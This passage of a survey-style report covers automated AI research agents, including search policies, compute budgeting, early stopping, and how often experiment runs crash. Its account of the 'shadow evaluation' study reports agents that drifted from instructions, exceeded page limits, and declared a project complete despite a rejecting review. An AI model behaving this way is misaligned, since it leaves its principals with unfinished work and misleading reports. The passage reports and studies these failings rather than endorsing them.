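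A hypothetical example shows how the reward encourages safe ideas. Suppose a safe idea always runs and earns 0.31, while an ambitious one runs only 30% of the time, earning 0.33 when it does and nothing otherwise. The ambitious idea earns about 0.10 on average, so training favours the safe one. A researcher who can make several attempts would prefer the ambitious one.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem: showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer output, and penalizing ideas that resembled those of the previous round. None brought a clear gain in the early rounds, so the researchers stopped the experiments. The penalty kept the ideas varied but did not markedly improve the rewards.

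Reinforcement learning also used far more compute. On nanoGPT, each run took eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so the most that each method can have spent on training runs is

evolutionary search: 80 ideas × 10 rounds × 8 GPUs × 25/60 hours ≈ 2,700 GPU-hours

reinforcement learning: 128 ideas × 68 rounds × 8 GPUs × 25/60 hours ≈ 29,000 GPU-hours

At the $3.49 per GPU-hour that Zhou, Wang and colleagues assumed for their campaign, the limits come to about $9,300 and $101,000. The actual costs are lower because failed runs stop early. The comparison doesn't show that evolutionary search is better in general, because the two methods used different models. The search used Claude and GPT-5, while reinforcement learning needed a model that the team could retrain and used Qwen3-30B, which is weaker. Nobody has published the same comparison with one model for both methods.

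*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a better outcome from reinforcement learning. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to suggest ideas on ten data-science competitions and tested on 51 others. Training raised the average score over three attempts from 53.2 to 58.4, and the best of the three from 56.6 to 63.1. Training on ten tasks instead of one repeated prompt may have made the model less likely to settle on a few safe suggestions. The best of three attempts is a much easier test than the best of 128, so these results provide little evidence about rare breakthroughs.

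### Judging ideas by more than their score

An idea's score depends on both its quality and how well the agent carried it out. A promising idea with a bug or too little training can score below a mediocre one with polished code, and a policy based only on scores will drop the promising idea. Three systems from 2026, ARTS, AIM and DAGLoop, are designed to avoid this mistake.

In Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, a reasoning model chooses which node of the search tree to build on. It can read the code, training curves and error messages of every earlier run, so it can judge whether a poor result came from the idea or the implementation. It then lists several candidate experiments with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random, because the model itself tends to pick the first on its list. A cheaper model writes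 and runs the code.

On one task, classifying recordings of brain activity, an early approach turned the recordings into images and reached an error of 0.557 (lower is better). Two attempts to improve it raised the error to 0.565 and 0.702, but the training logs showed that both models were still improving when training ended. ARTS therefore kept the approach, refined it and reached 0.467. AIRA, which chooses by score, switched to a different approach, where its follow-up runs had errors of 4.08 and 9.43.

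Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS with greedy, tree and evolutionary searches on 22 tasks, with eight hours and one GPU for each attempt. ARTS had the best average result on 16 tasks, including two ties, and its overall score was 15.3% higher than the strongest alternative's. It was typically behind for the first hour or two, so a shorter test could have favoured the simpler systems. Some of its leads were very small. On a task about finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, it scored 0.551 and the evolutionary search 0.549, and each system had only three attempts.

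Juneja and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do the choosing while the search was under way. They gave it a reward of 1 for a result in the top 30% so far, zero for a weaker result that at least matched the baseline, and a penalty for anything worse. The threshold rises as results improve, so an idea that was good enough early on stops earning a reward. Training raised the model's average score on 12 tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result.

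One of the 12 tasks distorts these averages. The trained model predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic with a suspiciously high accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 83.0% for the best human result. Its accuracy counts as about 3.6 on the scale. Without this task, the averages would be about 0.52 and 0.77, still a clear gain.

The ideas stayed varied, whereas in Si and colleagues' experiment they had narrowed to a few. Each task's runs covered between six and ten categories of idea, and variety increased during training on three of the four tasks where Juneja and colleagues measured it. Training also raised the top scores, since the averages use the best result of each attempt. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the contrasting results.

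*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) organizes the search around ideas instead of versions of code. The system keeps a pool of ideas, most of them untested. In each round, a language model sorts the pool into groups of related ideas, ranks the groups, and ranks the untested ideas within each group. For each experiment, the model then chooses a group and an idea within it, deciding each time whether to exploit or explore. The system also checks whether the code carried out the idea. If the code did something else, the system rewrites the description to match, so that the result doesn't count for or against the wrong idea.

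One round of a real search shows why the system makes both kinds of choice. The system had 33 ideas, in four groups, for selecting the best training data for a language model. The top-ranked group sorted the data by properties such as its source, and its best score so far was 0.377. One experiment exploited at both levels by testing the top-ranked idea in this group, a refinement of the current best, but scored only 0.119. Another tested an idea ranked fifth among the group's six untested ideas, which sorted the data by its vocabulary, and matched the best score of 0.377.

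Choi and colleagues tested AIM on AutoLab, a collection of programming and machine-learning tasks. On five tasks about making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0%. The next-best system averaged 65.4%, DeepScientist 61.9% and the AI Scientist 56.8%. On five longer tasks, AIM averaged 55.8%, compared with 50.9% for the next-best system. They then removed parts of AIM on one task, where the full version scored 90.5%. Removing the grouping and ranking that organize its record of ideas lowered the score most, to 85.9%. The score fell to 87.6% without the check on the code and to 89.2% without the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting.

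Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, deal with ideas that contain several parts. Suppose a method combines a new way to represent the data (part 1) with a new loss that needs this representation (part 2). The total score doesn't show which part helped. Testing each part alone doesn't work either, because part 2 is meaningless without part 1. DAGLoop lets a language model list which parts depend on which and then tests each part on top of those it needs. If f is the score, the effect of part 2 is

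effect of part 2 = f(parts 1 and 2) − f(part 1)

DAGLoop can keep a part that doesn't raise the score if the part passes a test of whether it works and its purpose is to support a later part. One AutoLab task was to speed up a hash join, an operation that databases use to match records from two tables. DAGLoop first built a new kind of lookup table and checked only that it worked correctly. With this table alone, the program took 74.8 seconds. After DAGLoop added a faster way to search the table, the program took 0.04 seconds. A policy that requires every step to improve the score might have rejected the lookup table.

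Across 36 AutoLab tasks, DAGLoop averaged 0.646 and a general-purpose agent with the same language model averaged 0.583. DAGLoop did better on 19 tasks and worse on 10. Neither agent had an overall time limit, so some of DAGLoop's lead may come from running more experiments. A comparison on six tasks gives more direct evidence for the method. The full system averaged 0.537, compared with 0.500 when it tested each part without the other parts it depended on, and 0.491 when it had only the scores of complete methods. Each of these figures comes from two runs per task.

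### Does variety improve results?

The best evidence that variety matters comes from Audran-Reiss and colleagues, who worked with MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions in which agents can win medals by the same standards as human participants. They first analysed 11,000 attempts by agents with six different language models, which had used 264,000 GPU-hours. Their measure of variety is the entropy of the model types that an agent plans to use in its first ideas (up to five per attempt):

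H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of ideas that use model type k. If all the ideas use the same type, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over four types, it is 2. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. The stronger models planned an average of 3.5 types in their first five ideas, and the weaker ones 2.8. This could simply mean that better language models are both more inventive and better at everything else.

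Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the language model the same. They tested two agents, one using greedy tree search and one using Monte Carlo tree search, each with and without an instruction to come up with similar ideas. They repeated this ten times on 22 competitions. The instruction raised the share of tasks on which an agent planned no more than two types of model from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for the greedy agent and 8.4 points for the Monte Carlo agent.

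The experiment compared the restricted agents with agents behaving normally, so it shows that reducing variety does harm, but not that adding more would help. The normal agents were also instructed to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones, while the restricted agents were not, and this difference may account for some of the lost medals.

Newer work partly supports the finding. When Juneja and colleagues removed the step in which ARTS lists several ideas and draws one at random, its score fell from 0.809 to 0.506 on the brain-activity task and from 0.887 to 0.614 on a task of reading old Japanese handwriting. They also sorted 111 experiments by hand and found that 45% of ARTS's experiments tested a completely new idea, compared with 3% for AIRA and none for the evolutionary search.

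Zou and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match) between the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried and its final result across 324 attempts. Agents did slightly better when they moved further from the original code (0.12) and when their changes kept to a few main directions. OpenEvolve tried the most kinds of solution but stayed closest to the starting point, and it came fourth of the original six agents. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Zou and colleagues measured differences in the code over a whole search, while Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted types of model in the first ideas. Both results would fit with agents doing better when they start with varied ideas and then concentrate on a few directions.

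How much variety is worth paying for also depends on the task. Choi and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Suppose there are K possible directions, G of them are good, and nobody can tell which before testing. A system that tests C different directions finds at least one good one with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

C ≥ (K / G) × ln(1/δ)

If one direction in 20 is good, 14 tests are enough for a 50% chance of finding a good one, and 46 are enough for a 90% chance. If half of the directions are good, five tests give a 90% chance, and the rest of the budget can go to refinement. These figures assume that the agent implements every idea faithfully and that one test shows whether a direction is good, so real searches will usually need more runs.

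The AutoLab results roughly fit this picture. One task was to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models that can be done in many ways, few of them fast. AIM scored 90.5% on it, 5.2 points more than the best system that searches directly over code. Its lead was 2.8 points on a sorting task where the basic method is largely fixed. On the data-selection task, AIM scored 61.8%, while an evolutionary search that kept adjusting one good recipe scored 82.7%.

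## Deciding how much compute each idea gets

A search policy picks the next idea, but a system also has to decide how much compute to use testing it. Most ideas fail, so giving each one a full run wastes most of the compute. Systems can save compute by filtering ideas before the run, or by giving many ideas a short run and only the best ones a long run.

### Filters before a full run

A filter lowers costs only if it lets most of the good ideas through. Suppose it costs *f* per idea and passes a share *k* of all ideas on to runs that cost *b* each. If a share *p* of the original ideas would succeed, and a share *g* of those pass the filter, then

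cost per success = (f + k × b) / (p × g)

In a hypothetical example, a full run costs $20 and 5% of ideas would succeed, so each success costs $400 if every idea gets a full run. Screening each idea first for $1 and rejecting half of them lowers this to $220 if all the rejected ideas are bad. If the rejected half includes 45% of the good ideas, each success costs $400 again.

Different filters catch different errors:

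| Filter | Cost per idea | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with earlier ideas | very few tokens | repeated experiments | new ideas that are bad |
| Forecast by a language model | tokens | ideas that contradict known results | wrong predictions about new methods |
| Check on an ordinary processor | tokens and a little processor time | faulty logic, scoring rules or data | problems that arise only in training |
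| Trial training | minutes of GPU time | crashes and wrong data formats | effects that appear late in training |

Exact duplicates seem to be rare in short searches. In *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to five trials to find good settings for training a language model. An untrained agent used 80% of its trials for distinct configurations and only about 2% for repeats, and most of the others were malformed requests. Near-duplicates can be much more common. In Si and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, the model eventually proposed the same two changes almost every time, so a filter could have prevented most of those runs. But a strict filter might also have removed the idea that Wang and colleagues' agents successfully revived by giving each gene a separate weight.

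Forecasts are harder to get right. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supervises a language model's reinforcement learning while it is running. Three agents suggest changes and criticize each other's suggestions. Each agent then ranks the remaining candidates by expected benefit, strength of evidence, risk and how much the change would disrupt training. With three candidates, an agent's first choice gets three points, its second two and its third one. The points from all three agents are added up, and the top two candidates go to a final vote. *AutoRL* doesn't report how often these forecasts are right. The best evidence that forecasts help is still DeepScientist's comparison of selected and random ideas.

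Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, add a measurement to the forecast. Their system trains a language model to do better on a particular task. For each candidate strategy, it takes a few training examples and computes their gradient, which shows how training on them would change the model's parameters. It compares this direction with the one that would correct the model's current errors (fix) and with those that would preserve its correct answers in each subject (keep):

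score = cos(candidate, fix) + β × min(0, lowest cos(candidate, keep))

The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. β sets the penalty for damaging existing abilities. If β is 1, a strategy with a cosine of 0.30 for the corrections but −0.25 for one protected subject scores 0.05. A strategy with a cosine of 0.20 for the corrections and no conflict scores 0.20, so it ranks higher. The calculation takes minutes, compared with hours for a training trial. If no strategy scores above zero, the agent moves on to another problem without training anything.

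Checks on an ordinary processor use no GPU time. In AutoRL, an agent that wants to change the rule for grading answers can apply the new rule to stored answers, including ones that the old rule graded correctly. One proposal would have changed which parts of an answer the model learns from. A local check showed that the change had no effect when every part had the same weight, and the system never used it.

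Trial training comes last because it needs a GPU. The agent in ImproveAnyTask prepares a small sample of real data, checks its format, and trains briefly to confirm that the data load and the parameters change. Yao and colleagues tested these checks on six tasks, giving each attempt 24 hours on eight GPUs. The full system raised the model's average score from 47.4% to 59.0%. Without the checks, the score reached only 49.8%, probably because the agent lost time fixing errors during full-size jobs. When the agent chose strategies by its own judgement instead of using the gradient scores and a structured comparison of published methods, the average was 53.9%. These figures come from two attempts per task and measure the effect on the final score, not the GPU-hours saved.

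A short trial can't show whether the data suit the task. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, ImproveAnyTask made a model slightly worse. In one attempt, the agent trained on 70,000 examples, of which only 12,747 were multiple-choice. In another, 89% of the 15,000 examples repeated answers that the model already got right. A short trial would miss both problems because such data load and train normally, but a simple count would have revealed them.

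A system can also stop a weak run partway through. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model looks at the training curves every 15 minutes and decides whether to continue the run. Two rules protect ideas that start slowly: the model can't stop a run before the tenth training step, and its instructions forbid stopping one solely because of a warning sign such as an unusual gradient.

### Successive halving

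Successive halving turns early stopping into a fixed schedule. It gives every idea a small amount of compute, keeps the best ones, and repeats the process with more compute for each survivor. The original version keeps half of the ideas each time, but the share can be smaller. With 64 ideas and a quarter surviving each round, the schedule is:

| Round | Ideas | Units of compute per idea | Total units |
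|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The total is 256 units, compared with 64 × 64 = 4,096 for running every idea in full. If the survivors can continue from where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 208.

The method assumes that the best ideas in a short run are also among the best in a long one. In this invented example, they aren't (lower loss is better):

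| Units of compute | Loss of idea A | Loss of idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

B would win with a full run, but it drops out in the first round if at least 16 other ideas have a loss below 4.4 after one unit. Starting with 4 units per idea would give B a better chance, because it has nearly caught up with A by then. Running 64 ideas for 4 units each, 16 for 16 units each and 4 for 64 units each uses 768 units. That is three times as much as before, but still less than a fifth of the compute needed to run all 64 ideas in full.

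Such reversals happen in real experiments. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. In some of their small reinforcement-learning experiments, the best configuration was the worst one at large scale. Autoresearch's five-minute runs carry the same risk.

### Learning from small experiments

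One way to deal with reversals is to learn how the best settings change with scale. Guo and colleagues collected the results of language-model experiments that had used more than a million GPU-hours, so that an agent could look up the outcome of a configuration in seconds. They trained a small model on the cheaper experiments and then gave it one to five trials on expensive ones. They measured its regret, which shows how far the best configuration found is from the best possible one:

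regret = (best score − score found) / (best score − worst score)

Without training, the agent's average regret was 0.302 when it treated each experiment separately and 0.247 when it could see results from smaller ones. Training lowered the average to 0.035. In one case, the untrained agent chose a learning rate of 0.0055 for a model with 536 million parameters, while the trained agent chose 0.00195. The lower rate improved the result by only 0.67%, so a large error in the settings doesn't always make the result much worse.

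Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours over 30 tasks than searches that start from scratch. They had too few test tasks to measure this directly, so they extrapolated from the average GPU-hours per task. The saving also depends on spreading the compute used for the small experiments over many large ones, so a team with only one model to train would benefit much less.

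AutoRL makes all its changes to the main training run instead of using separate test runs. It applies them while the run continues or by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This matters most for long runs. One of Tang and colleagues' experiments lasted 14.7 days on 224 GPUs, or about 79,000 GPU-hours, and a separate run of that size for each idea would use far too much compute.

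In a smaller experiment, AutoRL supervised a four-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve mathematics problems. AutoRL generated 131 candidate changes, applied 20 and later withdrew four of those. A general-purpose coding agent with the same language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, applied six changes and withdrew three. That agent had to restart training for each change, often from an earlier checkpoint, so 122 of its 273 training steps repeated earlier ones. AutoRL repeated no steps and reached a best accuracy of 41.6%, compared with 32.1% for the general-purpose agent.

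Another experiment shows the value of correcting a training run before it ends. Training started with a faulty program for grading answers and no limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point. AutoRL corrected both during the run, and accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2% over 64 steps. In a run that kept the original settings, accuracy fell to 56.1%.

The disadvantage is that AutoRL's changes accumulate in a single run, so nobody can tell how much a particular change helped without a parallel run that lacks it. Withdrawing a change also doesn't undo what the model learned with that change active. The method is therefore better suited to improving a model than to finding out why it improved.

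### The shadow evaluations

In all these systems, people designed the rules for spending. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested what agents do when they have to manage a research budget themselves. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's original authors review the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

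The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first is about whether changes to a language model's parameters can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The second is about a detector that raises an alarm when new data make a certain kind of prediction model less accurate. Each agent had internet access, $3,000 of credits for model use, separate GPU credits, and six days, including a one-day extension. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). They could check their spending and remaining time at any point.

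The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU servers and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

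Five problems came up repeatedly:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as important findings.
- They didn't solve problems in the research design creatively. When AI reviewers criticized the design, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours and kept to a negative result for the rest of the project.
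- They used their time and money poorly.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given.

Much of this was a failure to divide compute between ideas. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses but dropped them after small tests too weak to settle the question. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. It then used much larger experiments to confirm a negative finding on several models. It tried a new method only near the end, and that nine-hour test on three GPUs failed. This is like running successive halving with a first round too short to identify the best ideas.

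The agents also left most of their credits unused. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, or 38% and 41% of the budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, although its own AI reviewer had just rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't understand how much they can do in an hour, because they learn from text by people, who work much more slowly. They point to a public benchmark on which people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

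### Would a better harness help?

The harness may have been at fault. Before the experiment, the researchers asked twelve of their co-authors whether a stronger harness could prevent a failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, also mentions experts who think that a harness with tighter controls would solve some of the problems. The OpenClaw bug supports this explanation too, since it forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time.

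Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs failed in the same ways despite this difference. The agents also had tools to restart with a fresh copy of themselves but rarely used them. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more computing time wouldn't fix.

The researchers also repeated the detector task with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's harness, Codex. A program restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found real data to test its detector on, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. This is the researchers' own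 judgement; they report no review by the original authors.

The second run weakens the objection but doesn't settle it. It covered one question, changed the model and the harness together, and used a harness that the team had spent less time improving. It also shows that a harness can affect spending, since the automatic restarts led to overspending instead of underspending. Separate budgets for each stage, like those in the later AI Scientist, might prevent both, but an agent would still have to decide which hypothesis deserves a larger test.

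Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness after reading the records of earlier trials. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. The team couldn't test Fable 5 as the researcher, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the study with newer models and more papers.

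Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. They have published the reviews and part of the agents' records so that others can check their conclusions.

AutoRL offers some indirect evidence about a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Of the 131 changes proposed with it, 110 concerned grading or data. Only three would have redesigned the learning rule, and none of those reached the training run. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents can repair and tune an existing method but struggle to develop a fundamentally new one. Their system may exaggerate this difference, because it treats interrupting the training as a drawback and so favours small changes.

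### Compute limits and measured ability

A tight budget can also make an agent look less capable than it is. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measured how an agent's results change with its token limit. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens.

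Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80% of cybersecurity tasks that take people about 2 hours, and that with 50 million, they complete the same share of tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so estimated progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the higher limit. A research system that keeps a token limit chosen for an older model may therefore reject ideas that a newer model could carry out.

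A larger budget might not have improved the papers in the shadow evaluations, since both Claude agents stopped with more than half of their credits left. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Open-ended research gives similarly weak feedback, because there is no quick way to test whether a hypothesis is worth another week of work.

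## Runs that crash or stop early

Most of the failed DeepScientist tests that experts sampled had stopped early because of implementation errors. Such failures are at least visible, because they produce an error message or leave the run without a score. How much time and compute they waste depends on how late they happen and how long it takes a person or a program to notice them.

### When each failure appears

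| Cause | When it usually appears | Compute lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| The edit doesn't fit the existing code | before the run | tokens only |
| Syntax error or missing package | in the first minute | very little |
| Missing file or data of the wrong shape | when the program first needs the file or data | minutes, or the whole run if the error is in the evaluation |
| Too little GPU memory | often in the first minutes, sometimes much later | minutes to hours |
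| Numerical breakdown | at any point in training | everything after the breakdown |
| Time limit | at the limit | the whole run, unless it saved its progress |
| Hardware fault | at any point | everything since the last save |
| Orphaned job | after the agent has stopped | everything until someone cancels the job |

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) has figures on failed jobs that people ran on two clusters. Jobs with import errors, where a program can't load a package, failed after a median of 0.4 minutes and used about one GPU-hour each on average. Jobs that ran out of memory failed after a median of 14.5 minutes, but some failed so late that the average was more than five hours. These jobs ran on an average of 572 GPUs and used about 4,100 GPU-hours each, so small automated experiments would lose far less.

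Numerical breakdown happens when values in the model grow until the computer can't represent them, often because the learning rate is too high. The loss is then no longer a valid number, but many training scripts keep running. If a ten-hour run on eight GPUs breaks down after one hour, an automatic check that stops the run when the loss becomes invalid saves 72 GPU-hours.

Agents sometimes stop healthy runs because they misjudge how long the runs have taken. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes four cases in which an agent confused elapsed time with CPU time, which adds up the time used by all processor cores. A program that keeps 20 cores busy for ten minutes uses 200 minutes of CPU time. The agents believed their scripts had been running 13 to 42 times longer than they had, so they ended the training.

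In two of 27 trials, the coding agent Claude Code accidentally shut itself down while trying to stop other processes. A training job that keeps running after its agent shuts down becomes an orphan. It still holds a GPU, but no agent is waiting for the result.

Hardware faults mostly affect large jobs. On the Meta clusters covered by *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), these faults hit fewer than 1% of jobs but affected 19% of GPU runtime. They matter for a two-week training run but rarely for a series of five-minute runs.

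### Si and colleagues' executor

The program that coded and ran the ideas of Si and colleagues, called the executor, has three parts:

1. The implementer sends each idea and the baseline code to a language model, which writes ten versions of the edit in parallel. If a version doesn't fit the baseline code, the model sees the error log and can revise it up to two times. The implementer keeps the first version that fits.
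2. The scheduler regularly checks for new code, works out which hardware the experiment needs and prepares a job.
3. The worker runs the job on GPUs and uploads the scores and logs. If the program crashes, the worker stops.

Writing ten versions makes it more likely that one will fit, but nothing checks whether the code works until it reaches a GPU. The executor also doesn't repair crashed programs, so its completion rate mostly reflects how well the language model writes code without seeing it run.

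Si and colleagues measured this rate with 50 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each problem. Claude first coded the ideas itself, and then GPT-5 coded the same ideas:

| Model that wrote the code | Post-training ideas completed | nanoGPT ideas completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 78% |

On post-training, 42 ideas produced a score when Claude wrote the code and 21 when GPT-5 did. The ideas were the same, so the difference must come from the coding. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than Claude did of its own, so it was probably weaker at this type of edit in general, not just worse at following another model's ideas.

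### Why crashes favour simple ideas

Most of the failed ideas needed complicated changes or packages that the environment didn't support. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed two related post-training ideas, and only the simpler one ran. It limited how much each word of an answer could change the model, with tighter limits for early words, and reached an accuracy of 59.8%. The other combined these limits with a second set for each group of answers, but its code failed, so there was no evidence on whether the second set would have helped.

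These losses compound over several rounds of evolutionary search, because only ideas that beat the baseline get variants. In a hypothetical example, half the ideas are simple, half are complicated, and both kinds are equally good. If 90% of the simple ideas run but only 40% of the complicated ones do, simple ideas make up 69% of those that get variants. If variants are as simple or complicated as the ideas they came from, their share rises to 84% after the second round and 92% after the third. If 80% of the complicated ideas ran, simple ideas would make up only 59% after three rounds.

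Si and colleagues' search slows this drift by asking for some completely new ideas in each round. Their reinforcement learning had no such protection, which probably helps explain why the model settled on two simple changes. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that repairs failed experiments, partly so that it can try riskier ideas without a crash ending the experiment.

### How often runs fail

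Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *CODESCIENTIST*, tested a system that writes the code for each experiment itself, using sample code for common tasks. The experiments were about AI agents in simulated environments such as text games. CodeScientist made five attempts at each of 50 ideas, and each attempt could use up to 25 rounds of debugging, six hours and $10. The 250 attempts ended as follows:

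| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Completed | 41% |
| Reached the limit on debugging rounds | 32% |
| Reached the time limit | 18% |
| Code too long for the model to write out | 9% |
| Reached the cost limit | 0% |

An average attempt took 131 minutes and cost $4.23. Counting unfinished attempts, each completed experiment cost about $10. The fourth problem is probably out of date, because the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could write only about 8,000 tokens at a time.

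People had chosen the 50 ideas from about 2,000 and added short comments. Six of the 50 (12%) led to a discovery that passed both an outside review and an internal check of the code. In an earlier pilot without human input, 100 ideas led to two discoveries (2%) that passed an internal review. The pilot's experiments also failed more often during debugging, so human selection may help partly because people avoid ideas the system can't implement. When Jansen and colleagues ran the 50 ideas again without the comments, they got four of the same six discoveries. These counts are all small, and results vary a lot between attempts.

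In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the published code of four papers and asked agents to rewrite them and run the experiments. Agents in this test, called AutoExperiment, had working software environments, but 69.4% of first attempts still crashed. The agents got the code running again in 29.1% of all runs, but the repaired code gave the right results in only 18.6% of all runs. More than a third of the repaired programs therefore gave wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one missing function and 9.6% of those with two.

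*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks based on 51 published papers. Each agent got a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and had 40 minutes to design, run and interpret the experiment. The best agent got everything right, with code that ran, in only 0.5% of the tasks checked. Problems with the software environment or missing packages accounted for 29.4% of the execution errors, and problems with scripts and files for another 23.8%. Only 3.2% were errors in operations on the data arrays. Many agents therefore failed before they had properly tested their version of the method.

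Failure rates are lower in newer studies but still vary widely. In *AlphaLab*, 38% of GPT-5.2's language-model experiments failed, mainly because the agent used commands that had changed in newer versions of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In the October 2026 campaign of Zhou and colleagues, 26 of 500 jobs (5%) failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but Zhou and colleagues had also built the training and evaluation software beforehand.

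Deep learning jobs that people submit also fail. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) compares job records from Microsoft and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Failed jobs used more than a third of GPU time in Microsoft's records and 9.3% in SenseTime's.

### Prebuilt environments and short first runs

A prebuilt environment contains the right versions of all the packages, so agents don't have to install anything. This prevents many of the errors that Kon and colleagues found, but it can exclude ideas that need other packages. Some agents avoid installing packages even when they can. In the neuroscience study, agents based on GPT-5.4 installed packages in about 25% of trials and sometimes rewrote standard functions instead. Agents based on Claude Opus installed packages in about 70% of trials.

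An environment that starts without errors may still not work. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can set up the software for published research. Of 181 failed attempts, 54.7% passed a general check and failed only when a second check looked for the results of the actual experiment. One task failed because one library was outdated, another was the wrong version and GPU software was missing. The best test of an environment is therefore a small version of the real experiment.

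*Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that requires a test, called a dry run, before every experiment. Over more than 30 days, dry runs found problems in 18% of planned experiments. Common problems were data of the wrong shape after a change to the model, missing import statements, and settings that no longer matched the code.

Many of these errors would have stopped the full run within minutes, so the saving in GPU-hours may be much smaller than 18%. A dry run saves the most when it goes through every stage, including evaluation and saving the model, because an error in the last line of a ten-hour script would otherwise waste ten hours. CodeScientist also starts with a small pilot experiment, which makes each round of debugging faster and cheaper.

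### Checkpoints, retries and automatic fixes

Checkpoints reduce the work lost when a long run fails. Without them, a crash at a random point in a 100-hour run wastes 50 hours on average. If the job saves its state every hour, the average loss is half an hour plus the time to restart.

Restarting works well for temporary faults. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports 4,322 jobs over two and a half years that failed within seconds of a GPU error. Most of the errors involved incorrect memory access, and they often disappeared when the job ran again. Retrying every failed job wastes compute, however, because coding errors recur on each run.

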